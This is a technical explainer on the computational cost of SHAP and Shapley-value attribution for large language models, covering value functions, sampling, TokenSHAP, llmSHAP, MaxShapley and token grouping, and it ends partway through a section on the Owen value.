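# Reducing the computational cost of SHAP and other classical explanation methods on large models

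## What SHAP computes and why it is expensive on a large model

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. If a classifier rates a film review as positive, an attribution method gives scores above zero to words that raised the rating and scores below zero to words that lowered it. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is one of the most popular families of such methods. It bases its scores on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it.

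In its general form, SHAP needs only the model's outputs. The user runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different parts missing, and works out from the results what each part contributes. SHAP can therefore be used on almost any model, but it is slow because the number of copies grows with the number of parts and each copy requires a run of the model. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) warned in *Explainability for Large Language Models* that SHAP can require so much computing power on models with billions of parameters that it becomes less practical for real applications.

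Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, according to Hart's encyclopedia entry *Shapley Value* (2008). Shapley's *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010) with using the idea to explain single predictions. The name SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had used the label "expectation Shapley values".

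### Turning a model into a game

Shapley's formula applies to a game, which is a set of players plus a rule that assigns a number to every subset of them. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a model is not a game as it stands. It requires a complete input and usually has no way to represent a missing feature, such as an absent third word.

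To apply SHAP to a large model, the user has to define the players, a masking method and a value function. The *players* are the units that receive scores. In a text they can be tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input), sentences or whole documents, and in an image they can be patches. A *coalition* is a subset of the players that stays in the input. *Masking* removes the other players by deleting them or replacing them with a neutral filler. The *value function* $v(S)$ turns the model's behaviour on the coalition $S$ into one number, and computing $v$ for one coalition is one *evaluation*.

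For a classifier, $v(S)$ could be the probability of the predicted class. For a language model, the blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* treats choosing the next token as classification and uses the logarithm of one token's probability as $v(S)$. In its example, the players are the eight tokens of the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", and the value of a coalition is the log-probability of the answer "No" when the model receives only the tokens in that coalition.

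*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results for each feature. The Shapley value determines only the last of these. Two people who run SHAP on the same model can therefore get different scores if they fill in the removed features differently. Chen and colleagues give an example with a linear model, where removed features are replaced with zero and a man's gender scores 0 or −10 depending only on whether the data code "male" as 0 or 1.

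The choice of filler also affects how many times the model must run. A fixed filler requires one run per coalition. The alternative, which *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) calls distributional removal, averages the output over replacement values drawn from data, so using ten draws requires ten runs per coalition.

### The formula

Let $N$ be the set of $n$ players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

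$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The square bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, or how much the value changes when $i$ joins the players already there. The sum runs over every coalition that $i$ could join. The fraction in front is the probability of picking $S$ by first choosing a size between 0 and $n-1$, with all sizes equally likely, and then choosing a coalition of that size at random from the players other than $i$. This is what Shapley means by a "coalition formed at random".

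An equivalent form uses orders in place of subsets. Imagine the players entering one at a time, in an order $\pi$, and write $P_i^\pi$ for the players who enter before $i$. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\bigr],$$

where the sum runs over all $n!$ orders. The two forms agree because exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ orders put the members of $S$ before $i$ and everyone else after. The subset form suits exact calculation. The permutation form suits estimation, since it is a plain average and one can estimate an average from a sample.

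Shapley's argument for this formula over others was that it alone satisfies four axioms. In the version that Štrumbelj and Kononenko give, with the value of the empty coalition written out, they are:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the whole effect: $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- **Symmetry.** If $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
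- **Null player.** If adding $i$ never changes the value of any coalition, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- **Additivity.** For two games $v$ and $w$ on the same players, $\phi_i(v+w) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(w)$.

Additivity is useful for text because the log-probability of a fixed sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. An input feature's Shapley value for the sentence is therefore the sum of its Shapley values for the tokens.

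Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from different conditions. They observe that six existing explanation methods all describe a prediction as a constant plus one term for each feature present. One of the six is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the behaviour of the large one around a single input. They show that the Shapley values are the only scores in this additive class with three properties. *Local accuracy* means that the constant and the feature terms sum to the model's output. *Missingness* means that an absent feature scores zero. *Consistency* means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not go down. The Shapley values are unique only for a given choice of players, masking and value function.

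### The example of "not bad film"

Suppose a sentiment model rates the phrase "not bad film", and the players are its three words. The model's score is 0 when all the words are missing, −1 for "not" alone, −4 for "bad" alone and 2 for "not bad". Adding "film" never changes the score, so "not film" scores −1, "bad film" −4, and the full phrase 2.

Three players can enter in six orders. The table gives each word's marginal contribution in each of them.

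| Order of entry | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| film, bad, not | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **−0.5** | **0** |

When "not" enters before "bad", it lowers the score from 0 to −1. When it enters afterwards, it raises the score from −4 to 2, a contribution of 6. Each case occurs in half the orders, so the average contribution is 2.5. The subset form gives the same value for "not" by summing four terms, with weights 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for "bad", 1/6 for "film" and 1/3 for "bad film": $-\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{6}{6} - \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{6}{3} = 2.5$. The three Shapley values sum to 2, the score of the full phrase, as efficiency requires, and "film" gets 0 because it is a null player.

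Scoring each word by how much the phrase's score drops when only that word is deleted takes much less computation. Zhao and colleagues describe this *leave-one-out score*, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, as the most straightforward way of explaining a model by perturbing its input. Without "not" the phrase's score falls from 2 to −4, so "not" gets 6. Without "bad" it falls to −1, so "bad" gets 3. Again "film" gets 0. These scores add up to 9, although the full phrase scores only 2.

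The surplus comes from an *interaction*, an effect that two words have together and neither has alone. Separately, "not" and "bad" contribute −1 and −4, which add up to −5, but together they contribute 2, so the interaction is 7. Leave-one-out credits all 7 to each word (−1 + 7 = 6 and −4 + 7 = 3) and so counts it twice. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that the Shapley value splits every interaction equally among the players involved, so "not" gets −1 + 3.5 = 2.5 and "bad" gets −4 + 3.5 = −0.5.

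Leave-one-out can also err in the other direction, by giving inputs too little credit. Štrumbelj and Kononenko use the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is true as long as either input is 1. If one input is hidden, the other still makes the answer certain, so both get a leave-one-out score of zero. If both are hidden and every combination of inputs is equally likely, the chance of a 1 falls to three quarters. The Shapley value splits that drop of a quarter equally, giving each input an eighth. This kind of redundancy is common in text, where a passage often states the same fact twice.

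The Shapley value is not the right answer to every question. "Bad" doesn't contribute −0.5 in any coalition. That number is the average of −4 and 3, and a reader who sees it alone would not guess that the word matters so much. Someone who wants to know what happens if an editor deletes "not" needs the leave-one-out score, which measures exactly that. Shapley values have the advantage of taking every context into account and adding up to the output. The main objection to them is the amount of computation they require.

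### Counting evaluations

The exact formula needs the value of every coalition, and $n$ players form $2^n$ coalitions. For a three-word phrase, that means 8 evaluations. Leave-one-out needs $n+1$, or 4, so the difference hardly matters for a phrase this short. Twenty players need 1,048,576 evaluations, which take about 29 hours for one explanation if the model takes 0.1 seconds per evaluation. Each additional player doubles the time, so thirty players take more than three years. For a prompt of a thousand tokens, the number of coalitions has 302 digits, and exact calculation is infeasible unless the model has special structure that a formula can exploit.

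Practical versions of SHAP therefore estimate Shapley values. One common procedure samples random orders of the players and, for each order, adds the players one by one, recording the value at each step. Each order of $n$ players takes about $n$ evaluations and gives one marginal contribution per player. With 1,000 tokens as the players and 100 sampled orders, this takes about 100,000 evaluations, or nearly three hours at 0.1 seconds each.

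A hundred orders is also a small sample, since each token's score is then the mean of only 100 marginal contributions, which may vary a lot. Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that, for a model whose output lies between 0 and 1, getting 99% of the scores within 0.01 of their true values would take about 65,000 samples per feature in the worst case. Real variances were much lower, and about a thousand samples per feature gave a reasonably low error on their small synthetic data sets. But a thousand orders on the thousand-token prompt would take 28 hours.

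Their experiments also show that explanations could be slow well before large language models. On a laptop, most of their explanations took less than a minute. The exception was a medical data set with 279 features, where explaining one prediction of a boosted naive Bayes classifier took more than an hour. That classifier is tiny by current standards, so the explanation was slow because it needed so many runs. With a large language model, each run also takes a lot of computation.

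### What one evaluation costs

A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate its cost for a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, at roughly

$$2P + 2\,L\,T\,d$$

arithmetic operations per token. Here $P$ is the number of parameters (leaving out the embedding tables), $L$ the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens in the context and $d$ the width of the model's internal vectors. The factor 2 arises because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still uses the same accounting. In models that send each token through only part of their weights, $P$ is the part in use.

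The second term comes from attention, which combines information across tokens in a transformer, and it grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues leave it out of their estimates because $d$ is far larger than $T/12$ in the models they studied. For a model of standard proportions with $d = 4{,}096$, attention adds about 2% at a thousand tokens and 20% at ten thousand, and it exceeds the first term only above about 49,000 tokens. For prompts of moderate length, a forward pass therefore takes about $2 \times$ parameters $\times$ tokens floating-point operations.

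For a model with 7 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one pass needs $2 \times 7 \times 10^9 \times 1{,}000$, or 14 trillion, operations. A processor that sustains 140 trillion operations per second finishes it in 0.1 seconds, the figure used above. On the same processor, a model with 70 billion parameters would take 1 second per pass, and the explanation with 100 sampled orders would take 28 hours instead of nearly three. Running many copies of the model in parallel on more hardware shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of operations, so most of the price stays the same.

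Length hurts more than size. A prompt with twice as many tokens has twice as many players, so each sampled order takes twice as many evaluations, and each evaluation processes twice as much text. For $m$ sampled orders over $T$ tokens the total is about

$$m \times T \times 2PT = 2mPT^2$$

operations. Ten times the parameters means ten times the cost, whereas ten times the tokens means a hundred times. At 10,000 tokens the 7-billion-parameter model would need more than eleven days for one explanation, even before the growing share of attention. (Masking by deletion roughly halves these figures, since the average coalition along a random order contains half the tokens. A filler keeps every copy at full length.)

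### The cost equation

All of this fits into one line:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{explanations} \times \text{evaluations per explanation} \times \text{cost per evaluation} + \text{overhead}.$$

The number of explanations was easy to overlook with classifiers, which make one decision per input. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, notes that a generated text or image contains many decisions, and a user could ask about any of them. In the Krusty Krab example, a reply of six tokens gives six explanations, with 8 × 6 = 48 scores. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Shapley values take a couple of hundred model calls or more, so six separate explanations would take at least 1,200. Redefining what is measured, for instance by scoring the reply as a whole, reduces the number of explanations.

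Most of the research tries to reduce the number of evaluations per explanation. Grouping tokens into sentences or documents leaves fewer players, and better sampling gets more accuracy out of each coalition. Surrogates, which are simple functions fitted to the sampled evaluations, can estimate the model's output for coalitions that were never run. Amortisation goes further by training a network to predict the scores, so that a new input needs hardly any evaluations of the large model. Gradient methods replace the masked copies with a few backward passes, which compute how small changes in the input would alter the output. *CWM* (2025) puts a backward pass at about twice the compute of a forward pass, so a gradient takes about as much compute as three evaluations.

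Each evaluation takes less compute if you run a smaller proxy model in place of the large one, or reuse stored intermediate results when two masked copies begin with the same tokens. A value function that computes the probability of a fixed reply also takes less compute than one that generates a new reply for every coalition.

Overhead is the computation an estimator does apart from running the model. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's own estimator, gets the scores by solving a weighted linear regression, which takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ players. For a thousand players that's about a billion operations, which is trivial next to the 14 trillion in a single forward pass. Richer surrogates take more computation to fit. With amortisation, training the explainer network can be the largest part of the total computation, and it is worthwhile only if the network is used for a large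 number of explanations.

Because the first three terms multiply, reductions in different terms compound. Grouping the thousand tokens into 50 sentences cuts the 100,000 evaluations to 5,000, and using a proxy model with a tenth of the parameters cuts the time per evaluation by a factor of ten, so the total falls from 10,000 seconds to 50. However, the scores are then for sentences rather than tokens, and they describe the proxy, so one has to measure how well they apply to the large model.

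## Deciding what to measure when the output is generated text

A classifier returns a number that can serve directly as the value of a coalition, $v(S)$, but a language model's generated text must first be converted into a number before Shapley values can be computed. The choice of conversion affects what the scores mean and how much compute each evaluation takes. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) calls the functions that map text to numbers scalarizers, and chooses between them based on whether the user can see the model's token probabilities or only its text.

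| Value function | Work per coalition | What the user needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the original response | One forward pass | Token probabilities | Depends on the exact wording |
| Similarity of a new response to the original | Full generation and a text comparison | Text output | Similar wording can hide a different answer |
| Grade from a judging model | Full generation and a run of the judge | Text output and a judge | Grades can change with the wording |

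### The probability of the original response

The cheapest option keeps the response that the model gave to the full prompt and measures how probable it remains when parts of the prompt are missing. Write $x_S$ for the prompt with only the players in $S$, and $y_1, \dots, y_R$ for the tokens of the original response. Then

$$v(S) = \sum_{t=1}^{R} \log p(y_t \mid x_S,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Since the response already exists, a transformer can process it with the masked prompt in one forward pass, which gives the probability of every response token without generating any text. If a 7-billion-parameter model processes 1,000 tokens in 0.1 seconds, a 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token response takes about 0.12 seconds per coalition.

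This also means that token-by-token explanations need much less computation than they seem to. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes building them in sequence, by explaining "No", appending it to the input without masking it, explaining the comma that follows, and so on. But one masked run can return the log-probabilities of all six reply tokens, so if every token uses the same coalitions, explaining the whole reply takes 200 runs instead of 1,200.

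Long responses have tiny probabilities. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.8, the whole response has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a length-normalised likelihood instead,

$$f(X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{t=1}^{R} \log p(y_t \mid X,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right),$$

which equals 0.8 in this case. Dividing by the length only rescales the Shapley values. The exponential does more, since it isn't linear, and the scores for single response tokens no longer add up to the score for the response.

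The choice of what to measure can reorder the scores. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) used gradients to rank prompt tokens by their influence on one output token, measured by that token's log-probability, probability or logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). The rankings from log-probability and probability had a correlation of 0.47, where 1 means identical order. The other two pairs had correlations of 0.57 and 0.62. These figures are for gradient scores and don't carry over to Shapley values, but taking a logarithm can reorder Shapley values too.

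The value function can also be the difference in probability between two outputs. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for explaining text-generating models, lets users attribute this difference to help explain why the model replied "No" rather than "Yes". One forward pass gives both probabilities if the outputs are single tokens, but longer replies need a pass each.

Log-probability can also miss the prompt's effect on later parts of a response, because the formula leaves the earlier part in place. Once that part has stated the answer, the rest may be easy to predict without the prompt. For example, a name that occurs twice may depend on the prompt only the first time. The probability of the original wording also falls when the model would give the same answer to a masked prompt in different words.

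### Generating a new response for every coalition

When token probabilities are unavailable, the user can generate a new response to each masked prompt and compare it with the original response. One measure in *Multi-Level Explanations* is the cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) also regenerates the output for each altered prompt and measures how much it differs from the original. TextGenSHAP, a method for long documents, treats the choice among candidate answers as a vote.

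Generating 200 tokens takes about as many arithmetic operations as scoring 200 existing tokens, but it takes far longer because the model produces them one at a time and the processor has to read all the weights from memory for each one. With 14 gigabytes of weights and a processor that reads 2,000 gigabytes per second, each token takes 0.007 seconds. An evaluation then takes about 1.5 seconds with generation, compared with 0.12 seconds with scoring alone, and an explanation with 5,000 evaluations takes two hours instead of ten minutes. Processing many coalitions together reduces the difference, since they can share each read of the weights, but it is larger for models that reason at length before they answer.

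A drawback of using similarity to the original response as the value function is that, without randomness in generation, leave-one-out scores can't be negative. The full prompt reproduces the original response and gets the maximum value of 1, so removing a token can't raise the value. With log-probability, a token gets a negative score if removing it makes the response more probable.

A judging model can instead grade how well each new response answers the question. This measures quality rather than resemblance, but the grades may be unreliable. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) reports a judge's grades for two answers to a question about the writer Connie May Fowler. Both answers called her a memoirist and cited the same two books, but one got 0.3 and the other 1.0. The model had written the 0.3 answer from four relevant sources and the 1.0 answer from those four plus an irrelevant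 one. In a Shapley calculation, the irrelevant source would have a marginal contribution of 0.7 to the coalition of four relevant sources. Repeating the judgment didn't help, since each answer got the same grade in all ten runs.

### TokenSHAP and its weights

Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, built a complete method on regenerated responses. It works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into $n$ tokens or longer pieces, and record the model's response to the full prompt.
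2. Form the $n$ coalitions that each lack exactly one token.
3. Add a random sample of other coalitions, with a sampling ratio $r$ that sets how many.
4. For each coalition, join the remaining tokens into a prompt and generate a response.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between this response and the original. The method compares TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give rare words more weight.
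6. Score each token by the average similarity of the coalitions that contain it minus the average similarity of those that don't, and normalise the scores.

Step 5 compares words rather than meanings. If all words had equal weight, "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" would have a similarity of 0.89.

Step 6 doesn't weight coalitions as the Shapley value requires. Suppose the sample contains all $2^n$ coalitions. Half of them contain token $i$, and each of these has a partner that differs only in lacking $i$, so the score before normalisation is

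$$\frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Every coalition has the same weight here, so the result is the Banzhaf value, another way of dividing credit in game theory. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) uses it deliberately, with the log-probability of a numerical answer as the value and four parts of a prompt as the players, and notes that it does not generally satisfy efficiency. The Shapley value instead gives every coalition *size* the same total weight. With 20 tokens, coalitions of 7 to 12 other tokens get 30% of the weight under Shapley and 83% under Banzhaf, because most coalitions are in that size range.

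Shapley and Banzhaf values can differ, for example when the inputs are a question and two documents that each contain the answer. The value is 1 if the model receives the question and at least one document, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 2/3 for the question and 1/6 for each document. The Banzhaf values are 3/4 for the question and 1/4 for each document, which add up to 1.25. Normalising them to add up to 1 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which still differ from the Shapley values.

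The July 2024 preprint contains both versions. In the text, Horovicz and Goldshmidt draw a coalition size at random, then a coalition of that size, and average the marginal contributions, which does estimate the Shapley value. Their pseudocode takes the difference of averages instead, and the published paper keeps only the pseudocode's version.

When the sample is small, the scores depend mostly on the coalitions from step 2. If there are no others, simple algebra turns the score into

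$$\frac{n}{n-1}\,\bigl(L_i - \bar{L}\bigr),$$

where $L_i$ is the leave-one-out score of token $i$ and $\bar{L}$ is the average of these scores. The ranking is then exactly the leave-one-out ranking. Read literally, the published pseudocode never goes beyond this case, because it caps the number of coalitions at $n$. The cap is probably a misprint, since the experiments use sampling ratios up to 1.

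The ratio doesn't stop exponential growth either. Without the cap, a ratio of 0.1 on a 20-token prompt requires generating about 105,000 responses, and each additional token doubles that number. A user with a long prompt has to lower $r$ until the sample contains little besides the leave-one-out coalitions.

Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts and checking whether these got lower scores than the original words. The average difference was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 for a language model prompted to rate the words. Assigning scores at random gave 0.017, though it should give a difference close to zero. About half of TokenSHAP's difference may be an artefact of the test, so the result is weak evidence that its scores are accurate.

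### When the same prompt gives different responses

Language models usually sample each token from a probability distribution, so the same masked prompt can produce a different response on every call. Shapley's axioms assume a fixed $v(S)$. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which axioms still hold when $v(S)$ varies between calls.

Efficiency fails if every use of a coalition triggers a new model call. Adding "not", then "bad", then "film" gives the marginal contributions $v(\text{not}) - v(\varnothing)$, $v(\text{not bad}) - v(\text{not})$ and $v(\text{not bad film}) - v(\text{not bad})$. They sum to the whole effect, $v(\text{not bad film}) - v(\varnothing)$, only because $v(\text{not})$ and $v(\text{not bad})$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If a second call for "not" returns a different response, the two values of $v(\text{not})$ don't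 cancel.

The fix is to store the first result for each coalition and reuse it. With stored results $v$ is fixed again, all the axioms hold, and the number of calls falls as well. For ten players, the variants compare as follows:

| Variant | Model calls | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley formula, fresh call each time | 10,240 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley formula, stored results | 1,024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
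| Sliding window of three players | 64 | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | 11 | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" entries for fresh calls are weaker guarantees than they seem. Naudot and colleagues prove that a player gets zero if adding it never changes any *observed* value. When responses are random, this condition will rarely hold, even for a token that has no effect on the model's probabilities. Such a token's score is pure noise, though it would average out to zero over many explanations.

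Even if each explanation stores its results, a second explanation of the same prompt can give different scores. Both sets will add up exactly, so efficiency doesn't show that the scores are accurate. Averaging several responses per coalition reduces the noise but doesn't restore efficiency if each average is recomputed from new calls whenever it is needed. Storing the averages reduces the noise and preserves efficiency, and it takes $k \times 2^n$ calls for $k$ responses per coalition. A log-probability value function avoids this randomness because it doesn't sample text.

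Like leave-one-out, the sliding window saves calls by evaluating only some coalitions. It calculates Shapley values among $w$ neighbouring players while keeping the others in the prompt, then moves along by one player, and averages each player's scores over the windows that contain it. The number of calls is at most $(n-w+1) \times 2^w$, which grows linearly with the length of the prompt when $w$ is fixed. But two players that never share a window are never absent together. If they state the same fact, each can score near zero because the other is still in the prompt, as with leave-one-out.

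Naudot and colleagues use a four-player game to show that the window breaks symmetry. Players $a$ and $c$ are interchangeable, but $a$ is at the edge and $c$ is in the middle. With a window of two, their algorithm gives the four players 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5. (The printed proof has 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 0, which doesn't follow from the algorithm but supports the same conclusion.) Players $a$ and $c$ therefore get different scores, and the total is 3.25 although the full coalition is worth 2.

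In the experiment, gpt-4.1-mini named a likely disease from a list of symptoms, and the value of a coalition of symptoms was the embedding similarity between the answer it produced and the original answer. Using stored results agreed most consistently with the full Shapley calculation. Agreement for leave-one-out fluctuated with the number of symptoms, and a window of three fell in between. The reference Shapley values were also noisy because they came from fresh calls. The study tested one model and timed only lists of four to ten symptoms, with two runs at each length.

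### What replaces the missing text

All of these value functions need a masked prompt. *Deletion*, which TokenSHAP uses, joins the remaining tokens. This takes less compute but gives words new neighbours and positions. *Padding* replaces each missing token with a placeholder token, which preserves positions. *Filler text* replaces the missing words with other words.

The choice of filler can greatly affect both the amount of computation and the quality of the scores. *ReAGent* (2024) scores tokens by replacing some of them and measuring how the probability of the model's next token changes. On a version of GPT-2, it compared replacements predicted by RoBERTa (a smaller language model that fills in blanks), random tokens, and random tokens of the same part of speech. The procedure took 244 steps with RoBERTa, 4,041 with random tokens, and 2,154 with random tokens of the same part of speech.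 RoBERTa's replacements also did best on a test of whether the high-scoring tokens are enough to preserve the prediction. But random tokens did far better than RoBERTa's on a test of whether removing the high-scoring tokens destroys the prediction (5.58 against 2.27).

Deletion and padding produce text unlike what the model saw in training. For example, "Is this the Krusty Krab?" might become "this Krusty?". The response may then show how the model handles broken text rather than what the missing words contributed. Shapley weighting makes this worse, because about half of the total weight falls on coalitions with fewer than half of the tokens. A chat model may respond to a fragment with a request for clarification, and a token can then get a high score for making the prompt intelligible.

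*Shapley in Context* (2026) defends baseline Shapley values, which represent missing features by a fixed baseline, because they satisfy axioms drawn from financial knowledge. According to the paper, these axioms allow meaningful comparisons between features in one model and between models. But the axioms concern how the scores behave once $v$ is given, so satisfying them cannot show that a model's output on a fragment is a good measure of what the missing words contributed in the original prompt.

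Another option is to accept the unnatural inputs. The results then show how the model reacts to missing words, which is still real behaviour. This works for debugging, but it's less convincing as an account of how the model used an ordinary, complete document.

The remaining replies to the objection change the inputs. Filling the gaps with predicted text keeps the input fluent, but it can add information or restore the word the user meant to remove. Leave-one-out removes only one token at a time, so the input stays close to the original, but it misses redundancy between tokens. If the players are whole documents, every coalition is still readable text, and the objection is much weaker.

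### MaxShapley: a value function with cheap, exact Shapley values

One can choose a value function whose Shapley values are easy to calculate, instead of estimating Shapley values for one that takes a lot of compute to evaluate. Patel and colleagues do this for generative search, where a system retrieves documents and a language model writes an answer from them. The players are the documents, and the aim is to divide credit, and perhaps payment, among the publishers. The direct approach generates and grades a new answer for every subset of documents, so six documents require 64 answers and 64 grades.

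MaxShapley leaves the answer as it is. A language model splits it into key points, then scores from 0 to 1 how well each document supports each point. Let $s_{ij}$ be the support of document $i$ for point $j$, and $w_j$ the weight of that point. The value of a set of documents is

$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij},$$

with a maximum of 0 for the empty set. Each point counts only through its best supporting document. With six documents and four key points, the method needs 24 short support judgments, or fewer calls if it batches them, and no further model runs.

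By additivity, the Shapley values for the sum are the weighted sums of the Shapley values for the separate points. For a single point, the method sorts the $m$ support scores from lowest to highest, $s_1 \le \dots \le s_m$, and sets $s_0 = 0$. The document in position $r$ then gets

$$\phi_r = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{s_\ell - s_{\ell-1}}{m-\ell+1}.$$

Suppose three documents have support scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three cover the range from 0 to 0.2, so each gets a third of it, about 0.067. Two of them cover the range from 0.2 to 0.5 and get 0.15 each. Only the strongest covers the last 0.4, so it gets all of it. The Shapley values are therefore about 0.067, 0.217 and 0.617, which add up to 0.9. Splitting each range equally is correct because, when documents are added in random order, each document that covers the range is equally likely to be the first of them added and so raise the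 maximum through it.

Sorting takes on the order of $m \log m$ operations, compared with $m^2$ for Lundberg and Lee's routine for maximum functions. Model calls use most of the compute, though, so not having to run any model on subsets of documents saves more. The formula also handles redundancy well. If two documents each support a point at 0.9 and no others do, each gets 0.45, whereas leave-one-out on the same value function would give both zero. However, the second document adds nothing to the total. For cases where independent confirmation is valuable, Patel and colleagues describe a variant in which each further supporting document adds a fraction of the first one's value.

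The researchers tested MaxShapley on questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQUE, where an answer combines facts from several documents, and from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries. They relabelled 100 questions from each of the first two datasets and 95 from MS MARCO by hand, with six documents per question, and used GPT-4.1 nano as the main model. On MuSiQUE, the overlap between MaxShapley's top documents and the human labels was 0.88, where 1 is perfect, and the method used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values by regenerating and grading answers. KernelSHAP, the regression-based estimator, needed about 15 times as many tokens as MaxShapley for similar overlap.

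MaxShapley's ranking of documents agreed strongly with the exact Shapley ranking on HotpotQA and MuSiQUE, with a rank correlation above 0.5. KernelSHAP needed 7 to 9 times as many tokens to match it. Patel and colleagues classify the agreement on MS MARCO as only moderate (between 0.26 and 0.49) and attribute the drop to confusing documents, which affected all the Shapley methods. KernelSHAP needed 4 times as many tokens to match MaxShapley there. The exact calculation may also be a poorer standard on MS MARCO, because its judge had reference answers only for the other two data sets. MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the exact calculation did on both MS MARCO and HotpotQA.

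The results also depend on how the model splits the answer into key points. On 30-question samples, skipping the step that removes redundant points raised the overlap from 0.76 to 0.89 on MuSiQUE but lowered it from 0.78 to 0.73 on MS MARCO.

The Shapley values are exact only for the max-sum function, which measures judged support for an answer rather than what caused the model to write it. If the model answered from memory, a document that happens to contain the same fact still gets credit. A document that misled the model without supporting anything in the answer gets zero, and no document can get a negative score. These properties may suit a scheme for paying publishers, but they don't suit an investigation of why the model made a mistake.

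*TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar trade at the level of tokens. For each token in the context, it stores an embedding of the words before it. To explain a response token, it finds the stored embeddings closest to the embedding of the words before it, and each of these neighbours votes for the context token that followed it. A coalition of context tokens has a value of 1 if its vote picks the response token and 0 otherwise. Computing exact Shapley values takes time proportional to the number of context tokens if one neighbour votes, or to the square of that number if more do, and never requires running the language model on a masked prompt.

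On questions about Wikipedia pages, TokenShapley found the labelled evidence about as well as ContextCite, which fits a linear surrogate to masked runs of the model. TokenShapley had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.417, and ContextCite had 0.412 with 256 runs. Xiao and colleagues also removed the top-scoring sentences from news articles and measured how far the log-probability of the model's summary fell. With Llama 3, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for ContextCite with 64 runs. ContextCite has an advantage on this measure because it fits its scores to the same log-probabilities. But the measure tests which sentences the model relied on, and ContextCite's masked runs identified those better than TokenShapley's value function, which needs less computation.

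## Grouping tokens into fewer players

The number of evaluations an explanation needs depends mostly on the number of players, which the user chooses. A 1,000-word text can be a game with 1,000 players, one per word, or with 10 players if each of its ten paragraphs is added and removed as a block. Ten paragraphs form only 1,024 coalitions, so computing their exact Shapley values takes less than two minutes at 0.1 seconds per evaluation.

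Masked inputs also stay readable when the players are whole paragraphs, but a paragraph's score doesn't show which of its sentences mattered. Many methods therefore score large units first and then split some of them. TextGenSHAP and AttriBoT do this and also reduce the computation needed for each model run, while ContextCite scores units of one preset size, such as sentences.

### The Owen value

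The Owen value adapts the Shapley value to players in fixed groups. It averages a player's marginal contributions only over orders in which each group's members enter consecutively. If the players are sentences and the groups are paragraphs, each of the other paragraphs is either complete or absent when a sentence enters.

Let the groups be $B_1, \dots, B_m$, and let player $i$ belong to $B_k$, which has $b$ members. Write $Q_H$ for all the players in a set $H$ of other groups. The Owen value is

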